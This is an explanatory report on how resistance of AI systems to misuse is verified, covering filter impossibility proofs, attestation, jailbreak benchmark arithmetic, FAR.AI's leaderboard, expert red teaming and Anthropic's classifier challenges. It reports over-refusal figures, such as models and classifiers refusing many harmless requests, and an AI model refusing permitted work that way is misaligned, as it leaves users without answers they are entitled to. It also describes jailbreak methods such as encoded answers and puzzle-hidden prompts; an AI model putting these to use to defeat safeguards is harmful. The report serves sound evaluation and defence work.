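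This is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone. But the theorem doesn't apply if training removes the bad behavior completely, and the attacker needs sentences typical of the bad part of the model. Nobody can extract that part directly, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to behave badly. They tested traits such as agreeableness, so the experiments don't show that a few sentences would produce competent help with a weapon.

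In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues study filters that judge what a text means. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property (other than properties that all programs have or none do). It follows that no filter can correctly identify all the malware a model might write. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge.

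Their other argument covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the user can have the model put its answer into any reversible code, and that the filter sees only the encoded answer. Any innocent-looking answer could then be a harmful one in code, so the filter must block everything or nothing. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the request, as the output classifier in the example by Clymer and colleagues does.

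Amer and colleagues show more generally that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. When there is no such algorithm, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. Real systems limit the length of an answer, which makes the set of forbidden answers finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, but the proof doesn't include a method for building it.

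A real filter also has to be fast. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter on prompts can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are calculations that take a set amount of time even with many computers. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

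The theorem shows only that such a model could exist, and someone would have to design it to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that the design may be contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence that any current model has the weakness. Ball and colleagues also prove that filters on answers can fail even with more computing power than the model. In that proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a hidden fact that no filter can work out in a reasonable time.

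None of these theorems shows that attacks on current systems take little effort, or how long an attacker would need to get useful help from a real system with all its safeguards on. In the construction by Ball and colleagues, an attacker can produce the hidden prompts quickly, but only because Ball and colleagues designed the model to decode them. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum on a filter's average error. The theorems also don't show that layers of safeguards are useless, because they leave out identity checks, bans and updates that block old jailbreaks. Even a flawed filter could delay an attacker for much of the six months allowed in the running requirement. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring, which are the usual responses in computer security to problems that nobody can solve completely.

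The theorems do count against any general promise of perfect resistance. In June 2026, US officials demanded that bypasses be ruled out, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Amer and colleagues would instead specify a tolerated error rate for a particular use and attacker. Testers can then estimate the error rate statistically.

### Proofs about the deployed software

Formal methods work better on the ordinary software around a model. "Every answer passes through the filter before the user sees it" is a requirement about the order of events, so proving it doesn't require a definition of harm.

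*Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs about the software boundary between an AI model and the outside world. These proofs can cover any rule about actions that the boundary controls, such as a rule that an agent may never write to a certain folder. They apply to a formal model of the software, so bugs in the running code, the operating system or the hardware can still let the agent break the rule.

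Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for a monitor that observes each action of a running program and can stop it. Such a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, even though no filter could always determine from the program's text whether the program would take them. This is a good argument for controlling what agents do instead of judging their instructions beforehand. The monitor doesn't help when the harmful action is giving a person an answer, because it would have to judge the answer's content.

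An outsider also needs evidence that the approved software is what the developer actually runs. Confidential computing can provide it. Special hardware runs a program in an isolated area and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact code. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular filter:

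1. The developer publishes the filter's code and loads it into the isolated area, together with the private agent.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the published code.
3. For each answer, the hardware signs a document containing that fingerprint and a fingerprint of the request and answer.
4. The user calculates the same fingerprints and checks that they match.

Jin and colleagues altered the filter, the signed document or the answer in 210 trials, and the check detected every change. The system increased response times by 34% on average, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one. Users must also trust the company that provides the hardware, in this case Amazon.

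Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety. In their experiments, one of the filters caught only 54% of unsafe content, and an attestation that it ran doesn't make it catch more. Publishing the filter also lets people practice getting past it.

Attestation can also show that the model in use is the one that testers examined. This was a major subject at a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026. FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, describes this kind of proof as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign a model's answers to tie them to a specific set of parameters.

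The workshop report compares several ways to do this:

- Confidential computing requires trust in the hardware maker and gives limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. Current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose parameters take up several terabytes of memory.
- Zero-knowledge proofs show that a calculation was correct without revealing the parameters. They have been far slower than running the model itself, although the gap has narrowed over the last two years.
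- Recomputation means running a sample of requests again and comparing the answers. The difficulty is that the same model can give slightly different results on the same input.

Misuse testing requires identifying the classifiers and other safeguards as well as the model, because much of the resistance comes from those safeguards. The event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), raises the question of how far outsiders could detect changes to classifiers or standing instructions just by testing the system. Frequent updates add to the difficulty. The developer in the example by Clymer and colleagues retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, so a proof that nothing has changed since the test would fail after a day. An attestation would instead have to show that each change followed an approved procedure, and someone would still have to check that the procedure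 preserves the resistance testers measured.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much broader proofs. In an approach called guaranteed safe AI, a developer would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes. A verifier would then check a proof that the AI system's actions meet the specification.

The best argument for seeking a proof is that it covers attacks no tester has thought of. Proof has worked for some conventional software, including an operating-system kernel that Amer and colleagues cite. It may also be getting cheaper. At the May workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could help eliminate vulnerabilities in software and hardware. That would make it harder for people who want to misuse a model to steal it or switch off its filter.

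Ball and colleagues object to a related proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others, in which a "Scientist AI", a trustworthy AI without goals of its own, checks the work of a less trustworthy one. They argue that a checker weaker than the system it checks will miss some harmful prompts, and that if the checker is equally capable, there is little reason to use the untrusted system at all. This objection is less persuasive for misuse, where the developer mainly distrusts the user. A developer could reasonably pay for a second, equally capable model to check requests, and the theorem about fast filters would not apply to that model.

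The need for a specification is a more serious problem. A developer can list the forbidden actions for an agent that operates a machine or a bank account, but writing a specification is much harder for a system that answers questions. Whether an explanation of how a virus spreads leads to harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, so the mathematical model of the world would have to include the reader. Amer and colleagues prove a theorem about harm caused through a recipient, but they assume that the recipient carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that the theorem applies to a person only if that person would follow instructions in the same way.

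## What do standard attack suites measure, and what have they found?

Without a proof that a system resists misuse, testers have to try attacks and count how many succeed. A standard attack suite makes that count repeatable by fixing in advance the harmful goals, the attacks, the grader that decides whether each answer gives harmful help, and the pass mark. Two suites that differ in any of these can give very different scores for the same system.

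Even two scores with the same name may not be comparable. HarmBench, an early suite, originally applied 16 attack methods to each harmful request and graded the responses with its own classifier. Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard also publishes HarmBench scores, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the leaderboard sends each request without an attack and uses a different classifier. A good score on the leaderboard shows that a model refuses harmful requests made openly, but it isn't evidence about jailbreaks.

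### The arithmetic of attack testing

The basic measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produce harmful help / all attempts

Suppose a tester tries ten attacks on each of 100 harmful goals, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate is 5%, but very different systems could produce it. A single attack might work on half the goals, which would be a serious jailbreak. Or all ten attacks might work on the same five goals, perhaps because those requests were barely harmful. Testers therefore need to report which attacks worked on which goals as well as the overall rate.

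Attackers can also try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 2%, 50 tries would succeed at least once 64% of the time. This calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published data in December 2026 that can be used to test these assumptions. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), Arena ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times each on 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no network connection. The models complied in about 15% of single runs. At that rate, the same calculation predicts that 56% of requests would succeed at least once in five runs, but only 28.8% did.

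The formula overestimates because some requests are much harder than others. A model that always answered 15% of requests and never answered the rest would still have answered only 15% after five runs. Testers should therefore measure the success rate over repeated tries, as Arena did, instead of calculating it from a single-try rate. However, Arena repeated identical requests, and an attacker who rewords them might succeed more often.

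A third formula applies when every attempt fails. If n independent attempts produce no success, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly:

3 / n

The upper bound is the success rate at which n attacks in a row would all fail only 5% of the time. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures. The bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those tested, so 3,000 failed role-play attacks give no bound on the success rate of attacks that use a cipher.

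Finally, a tester can estimate what an attacker would pay to find an attack that works:

expected cost = cost of testing one candidate / share of candidates that work

If a candidate costs $4 to test and 5% of candidates work, an attacker can expect to spend $80 to find one that works. If none of the n candidates tested works, the tester can use the upper bound of 3/n as the share. Dividing the cost per candidate by 3/n gives an estimated minimum cost to an attacker of a third of what the tester spent on the failed search. A larger testing budget therefore raises this minimum even if the system stays the same.

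### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which FAR.AI published in July 2026, uses most of this arithmetic. Its suite has 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals are technical requests that are dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose.

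The attacks are built from a set of 67 static techniques. Of these, 23 can carry the harmful request, 21 support it, 17 change its encoding or medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. FAR.AI adapted most of them from public sources instead of copying them, since developers tend to block widely shared prompts. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 that a program chose at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

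Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 goals would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested them in stages:

1. Try each combination on eight goals in each domain, and drop it from any domain where it fails on more than half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new goals in that domain, with the same pass mark.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 goals. A combination that succeeds on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

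The final pass mark is 54 goals, and each half of the set has only 36, so a combination that worked only on technical requests, or only on openly malicious ones, would fail.

FAR.AI tested the current models in June and July 2026 and found:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
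| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The attacks clearly made the models more likely to answer. When FAR.AI made the same 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

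About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert's combinations did best in the domains where random search had already done well, which suggests that they exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3.

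FAR.AI tested hosted systems through the developers' own interfaces, with their filters running. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every undisguised request before the model produced an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked most undisguised requests about biology and cyberattacks but only a few in the other three domains. No combination was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in those three domains either, so its other safeguards must have stopped the attacks there. The tests sent requests directly through a programming interface, so they did not cover agents' tools. FAR.AI's cost formula also leaves out banned accounts and false identities.

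### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. A real attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, but does need to know that one is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for a careful attacker, who tries each combination eight times, drops it if it fails more than half the time, and tests the survivors thoroughly. In simplified form:

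cost = price per attempt × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (candidates / successes) × redundancy

Here s is the share of candidates that survive the first eight attempts. A thorough test takes 103 attempts, the number the attacker needs to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and grows if they are variations on one idea. Ten near-copies are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated attacks because they all lie in the same part of the search space.

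As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates survive. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs about 88 cents. If one candidate in 25 works, the search costs about $22, and a redundancy factor of 2 doubles that to $44.

With FAR.AI's data, the formula gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing for either model. The models kept the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, but the order of the domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cyber, which it treats as the model's weakest domain. In the fuller estimate, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where random search succeeded. The figures show that one model is much easier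 to break than another, but they are a poor basis for ranking the domains within a model.

The search had no successes against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with about three, following the 3/n rule, and report the result as a minimum of $14,200. This is only a lower bound because a search can fail whether universal jailbreaks are absent or just rare. After 1,000 randomly chosen combinations fail, up to about 0.3% of combinations could still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million.

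The exact figure also deserves little weight, because it mainly reflects how hard FAR.AI looked for a successful attack. It is the same for every model and domain without a success, although the models' prices differ. It is also the same for an attacker who runs all 103 attempts on every candidate, even though the formula implies that a careful attacker would abandon most failing candidates after eight attempts.

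### Errors by the grader

A suite that produces hundreds of thousands of answers needs an automated grader. FAR.AI's grader has three parts, which check whether an answer complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer must pass all three checks to count as a jailbreak. Members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers by hand. Compared with their final labels, the grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks.

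The effect on a measured success rate is:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

If the errors were spread evenly, a combination that truly worked on 75% of goals would score only 58% and fail FAR.AI's test. A combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to pass. In biology, the grader missed 33% of real jailbreaks, so even a combination that worked on every goal would score about 67% and fail. FAR.AI did find ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the errors can't be quite that even, but the published counts are probably too low.

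Timm and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the comparison between models. Their argument is convincing for Grok and Gemini, where the grader's miss rates were similar. It is less certain for Claude and GPT models, because the hand-labeled answers from those models included no real jailbreaks, so the grader's miss rate couldn't be measured.

A grader's false alarms distort results more when a system resists most attacks. If a grader wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers, a system that nobody had broken would get an attack success rate of 2.3%. With agents, the grader also has to check actions, because a model can act before it refuses. According to 凤凰网, this happened in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test.

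FAR.AI's grader doesn't check accuracy, so some of its jailbreaks may have produced detailed, relevant instructions that wouldn't work. Earlier research found that jailbreaks could make a model less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss disappears as models improve. Grading can also understate an attack's success. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) points out that a simple yes-or-no grade misses answers that leak only part of the harmful content.

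### MLCommons, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis

MLCommons measures how much worse a system does under attack than when people ask openly. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers before the attacks − share during them

A system that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 points. In the first version, from October 2025, the average gap was 19.81 points for 39 text systems and 25.27 points for five systems that also accept images. Of the text systems, 29 fell by one grade on a five-grade scale and six fell by two, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. None scored above the middle grade, "Good", under attack.

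The gap helps isolate the effect of the attacks but doesn't measure safety, because a system that answers every harmful request even without an attack has a gap of zero. The grader was also unreliable. MLCommons reports that it passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If those rates were the same before and during the attacks, they would shrink every gap by almost half, and the true average gap for text systems would be about 37 points. MLCommons considers the error rates too high for important decisions. It tested publicly available systems but withheld their names, so a buyer can't tell which scores include a vendor's filters.

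Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons from each model. The attacks come from public competitions, include conversations over several turns, and are fixed by the time Gray Swan uses them in the benchmark. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

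In the latest results, from November 2026, the break rates for chemical and biological weapons were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts at a 1.4% break rate would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Arena's data suggest that the real chance would be lower. The rates are listed by model, but they don't show whether the model's trained refusals or a separate filter stopped the failed attempts.

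Artificial Analysis, another testing company, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines five evaluations, one of which uses common jailbreak techniques. *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A closed model's score can therefore include its filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its trained refusals. The index fairly compares what an attacker would face, but it is a poor way to find out which developer trained its model better. It is also lenient toward open-weight models, because it doesn't retrain them as a determined attacker would.

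The index averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. A model can therefore offset some harmful answers by answering more harmless requests, so someone checking a safeguard requirement needs the two rates separately.

### Measuring false positives

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, leaving a student or a scientist without an answer. Testers measure false positives with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an early test set that pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a biology benchmark that checks whether models refuse dangerous requests while still answering legitimate researchers.

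*Fortress*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 500 public prompts on national security and public safety that experts wrote to get past safeguards. Each has a harmless counterpart, which might ask for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. For each harmful prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. Three AI models answer these questions, and the majority answer counts. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" results, so a score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was slightly harmful.

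Older results show why both measurements are necessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 12.96 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused fewer than 1% of them but had a risk score of 74.39. In the current ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60, with margins of error large enough that the order means little. These scores are about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they don't show whether the newer models refuse fewer harmless prompts.

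Fortress's scoring can also hide a filter's false positives. If a developer's filter blocks a harmful prompt, the prompt gets a harm score of zero. If the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale Labs doesn't count it as a refusal. A service whose filter blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures. A test of a deployed system should count every harmless request that goes unanswered, whichever safeguard stopped it.

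Even a low false positive rate can affect many people, because most users are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95 of them while blocking 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, and fewer than one in 100 blocked requests would be harmful. This calculation requires a false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic. Benchmarks such as Fortress use harmless prompts that deliberately resemble harmful ones, so they should produce more false positives than everyday use.

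### Counting the attacker's computation

If an attacker is allowed ten attempts, a model that complies on the first gets the same attack success rate as one that complies only on the tenth. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring how much computation an attack needs. They add up the arithmetic operations that the target, the grader and any attacking model perform, then plot how the share of harmful requests that have succeeded rises with that total. One summary of this curve is the computation needed for 50% of the requests to succeed.

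One study tested ten small open-weight models with three classes of attack: fixed templates, rewriting by an attacker model, and automated search that uses the target's parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the search needed more computation against larger models. Against a version 14 times larger than the smallest, it needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Templates also succeeded more often than the search against the larger version (94% versus 73% within ten attempts) and used about a seventeenth of the computation. A developer that tested only the search would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance.

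Training didn't always help either. One model was hardest to break after the first stage of its additional training and became easier to break in later stages. A version of another model with extra safety training resisted the attacker model better but was more vulnerable to parameter-based search, a difference that a single average would hide.

The amount of computation an attack needs is a sensible way to compare attacks, but a poor estimate of what would deter someone. The class of attacks that needed the most computation took at most ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes each. Against a hosted system, an attacker would probably worry more about bans, delays and the skill required, which computation doesn't measure. The experiments also tested models alone, without filters or accounts.

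### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to fixed suites is that they leave out adaptive attacks. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that adaptive attacks could break 12 defenses whose original tests had reported almost no failures. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that widely used benchmarks understate the risk from repeated attempts because they test single requests. Cisco sells AI security products, but its criticism fits most of the suites described here. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because searching separately for every combination and goal would have been too expensive, and it acknowledges that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest systems. Xander Davies explains in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that skilled people still get past those systems too.

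A standard attack suite is best defended as a minimum test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires only that no known or easily discovered combination of its techniques can reliably obtain help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues state explicitly that meeting the standard doesn't make a system secure. Failing it is much more informative because other developers already use defenses that stop these attacks, so a developer whose system fails can't plausibly blame the limits of current technology.

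This reply is persuasive when a system fails the test. A pass is weaker evidence, although it is harder for a developer to train its system for the test when the items are randomly sampled from 100 million combinations or kept private, as Gray Swan's are.

Even without such training, passing FAR.AI's suite wouldn't verify that a system meets the running requirement. The novice in that requirement has up to $30,000, about twice the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The novice could therefore search for longer than FAR.AI's estimate covers and stay within budget, even before trying adaptive attacks.

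## What does expert red teaming add, and how does it differ from verification?

A standard attack suite contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker to find weaknesses. An expert can revise an attack each time it fails, combine weaknesses in different parts of a system, and try attacks that aren't on any list. But the result depends on who took part and how long they kept going, so a red team that finds nothing may not have looked hard enough.

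### From war games to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Pentagon set up red team units and trained officers to challenge their colleagues' assumptions. In this military tradition, a red team criticizes a plan, often before anyone has carried it out.

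Computer security adopted the term "red teaming" for a more hands-on practice. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began assessing classified systems with teams that simulated attackers. Such a team attacks an existing system under written rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues consider emulating a real adversary the defining feature of the practice.

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, which at first looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. Few others in AI used the term "red teaming" before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Developers now apply the term to anything from a full security assessment to a narrow check of one feature, so readers can learn little about how a model was tested from the statement "we red-teamed the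 model."

### Red teaming compared with verification

Most red teaming has a different purpose from verification:

| | Expert red teaming | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses, including unexpected ones | Decide whether a stated requirement is met |
| Choice of attacks | Testers follow whatever looks promising | A plan fixes the attacks, or the attackers' limits, beforehand |
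| Repeatability | Low, because another team would try other things | High enough for another tester to check the verdict |
| Stopping rule | Often when time, money or ideas run out | When testers meet the success criterion or use up the planned effort |
| What finding nothing means | These people found no way in | The requirement survived a test of known strength |

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, while a red team can discover new kinds, which then go into new benchmarks.

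A red-team exercise can also serve as verification if it meets six conditions. For the running requirement, about a novice with six months and less than $30,000, they would work like this:

1. **A requirement fixed beforehand.** The developer writes down the requests and the attacker's limits before testing starts. Otherwise it could decide afterwards that a successful attack was out of scope.
2. **Attackers matched to the threat model.** The testers are at least as capable as the novice and have at least as much time and money, or enough extra skill to make up for having less.
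3. **Logged effort.** Each tester records hours, requests, spending and accounts. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours.
4. **Known access.** The testers use customer accounts, with the filters and bans that customers face. The developer records any extra help, such as a description of the safeguards.
5. **A success criterion.** A tester succeeds by collecting an answer to every request, each at least half as helpful as the unprotected model's.
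6. **Independent grading.** The graders have no stake in the verdict and don't work for the developer.

If 20 testers do this and all fail, the 3/n rule implies that up to about 15% of similar attackers might still succeed. This is much better evidence than an unstructured exercise provides, but it would take 20 people half a year each, and none of the exercises described below comes close to it.

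### The UK institute's search for universal jailbreaks

The UK's AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks in systems from the leading developers. It counts an attack as successful if the attack reliably extracts forbidden information that is roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an already public attack that worked on 98% of requests. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack, which worked on 89%. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

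The second system was clearly harder to break, but the roughly 40-fold increase comes from comparing only two systems. The 10-minute figure also excludes the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. If the seven-hour attack became public, the next person might need only minutes to break the system, until the developer blocked the attack.

Progress was also uneven. On the same kind of request, one recent system took 30 minutes to break and another developer's took five hours. One system took five hours to break on biology but only 10 minutes on another type of harmful request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, attributes the gains in *State of Jailbreaks* to developers' investment in safeguards rather than smarter models. He calls time a rough metric and notes that attackers improve too, so a system that takes a practiced team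 seven hours to break may be better defended than one that took the same team seven hours two years earlier.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is long for a subject outside biology, so developers may have extended their stronger safeguards to hacking. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened.

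These times are for experts, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. They still matter for the running requirement because a novice might be able to pay for an expert's work. At an assumed $500 an hour, seven hours of that work would cost $3,500, well under the novice's $30,000.

The immediate benefit of expert red teaming is that developers learn which faults to fix. The AI Security Institute, which passes its findings to developers, says its biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

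### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic trains on artificial examples, which a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic has published results from red-teaming several versions, and the table compares three of these campaigns:

| Campaign | Effort | Result | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
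| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four cleared all levels, one with a universal jailbreak | 0.38 points more than without classifiers, for the updated version |
| Successor, 2026 | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first campaign, in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's, the same pass mark as in the running requirement. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. But the system refused 44% of its traffic, so the result showed only that strong resistance was possible in a system too restrictive to be useful as a product.

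The campaign also revealed two problems that testing the classifier alone would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the filter had flagged an answer. The other was the automated grader. The best-scoring reports often earned their points with very long answers or with questions reworded to be less harmful. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the participants had attacked the weakest component, the grading.

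The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also be worrying. The data support his objection, since participants between them obtained passing answers to all ten questions, and even the hardest had a passing answer in four reports. Under the running requirement, the answers don't all have to come from one technique, so the system might have failed it if a novice had found all these jailbreaks on a forum. However, many of those answers were probably less useful than their scores indicate.

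The 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each, while the novice in the running requirement has roughly 1,000. That total isn't equivalent to several people working for six months each, because many people working briefly will often repeat each other's first ideas.

The public challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, says that nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. (All 339 participants passed the first level, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who never got that far.)

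Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and block new attacks. Both points are fair, but because of the second, the challenge did not test bans or rapid updates. A real attacker would also have had more than a week.

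Red teaming then changed the design. Further tests showed that some harmful answers seemed innocent when a filter checked them without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes classifiers that assess the request and the answer together. In the final version, a classifier that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more.

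Testers found one serious weakness in the final version, after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions. They report that this version had the lowest discovery rate of the four designs they tested, but one discovery is weak evidence that it is more secure. Testers had found five serious weaknesses in the previous design in 569,000 attempts. If the final version were no better than that design, and attempts were independent, a test of 198,000 attempts would find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the original design, which had 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, the probability would be 12%. The designs also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

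The fall in refusals is better supported, since Anthropic measured it on a month of real traffic. But the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the new design achieved, because a version of the original design that Cunningham and colleagues tested for comparison refused only 0.073%. These percentages are shares of all traffic, so they include any harmful requests that the classifiers were right to refuse.

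### A public competition against AI agents

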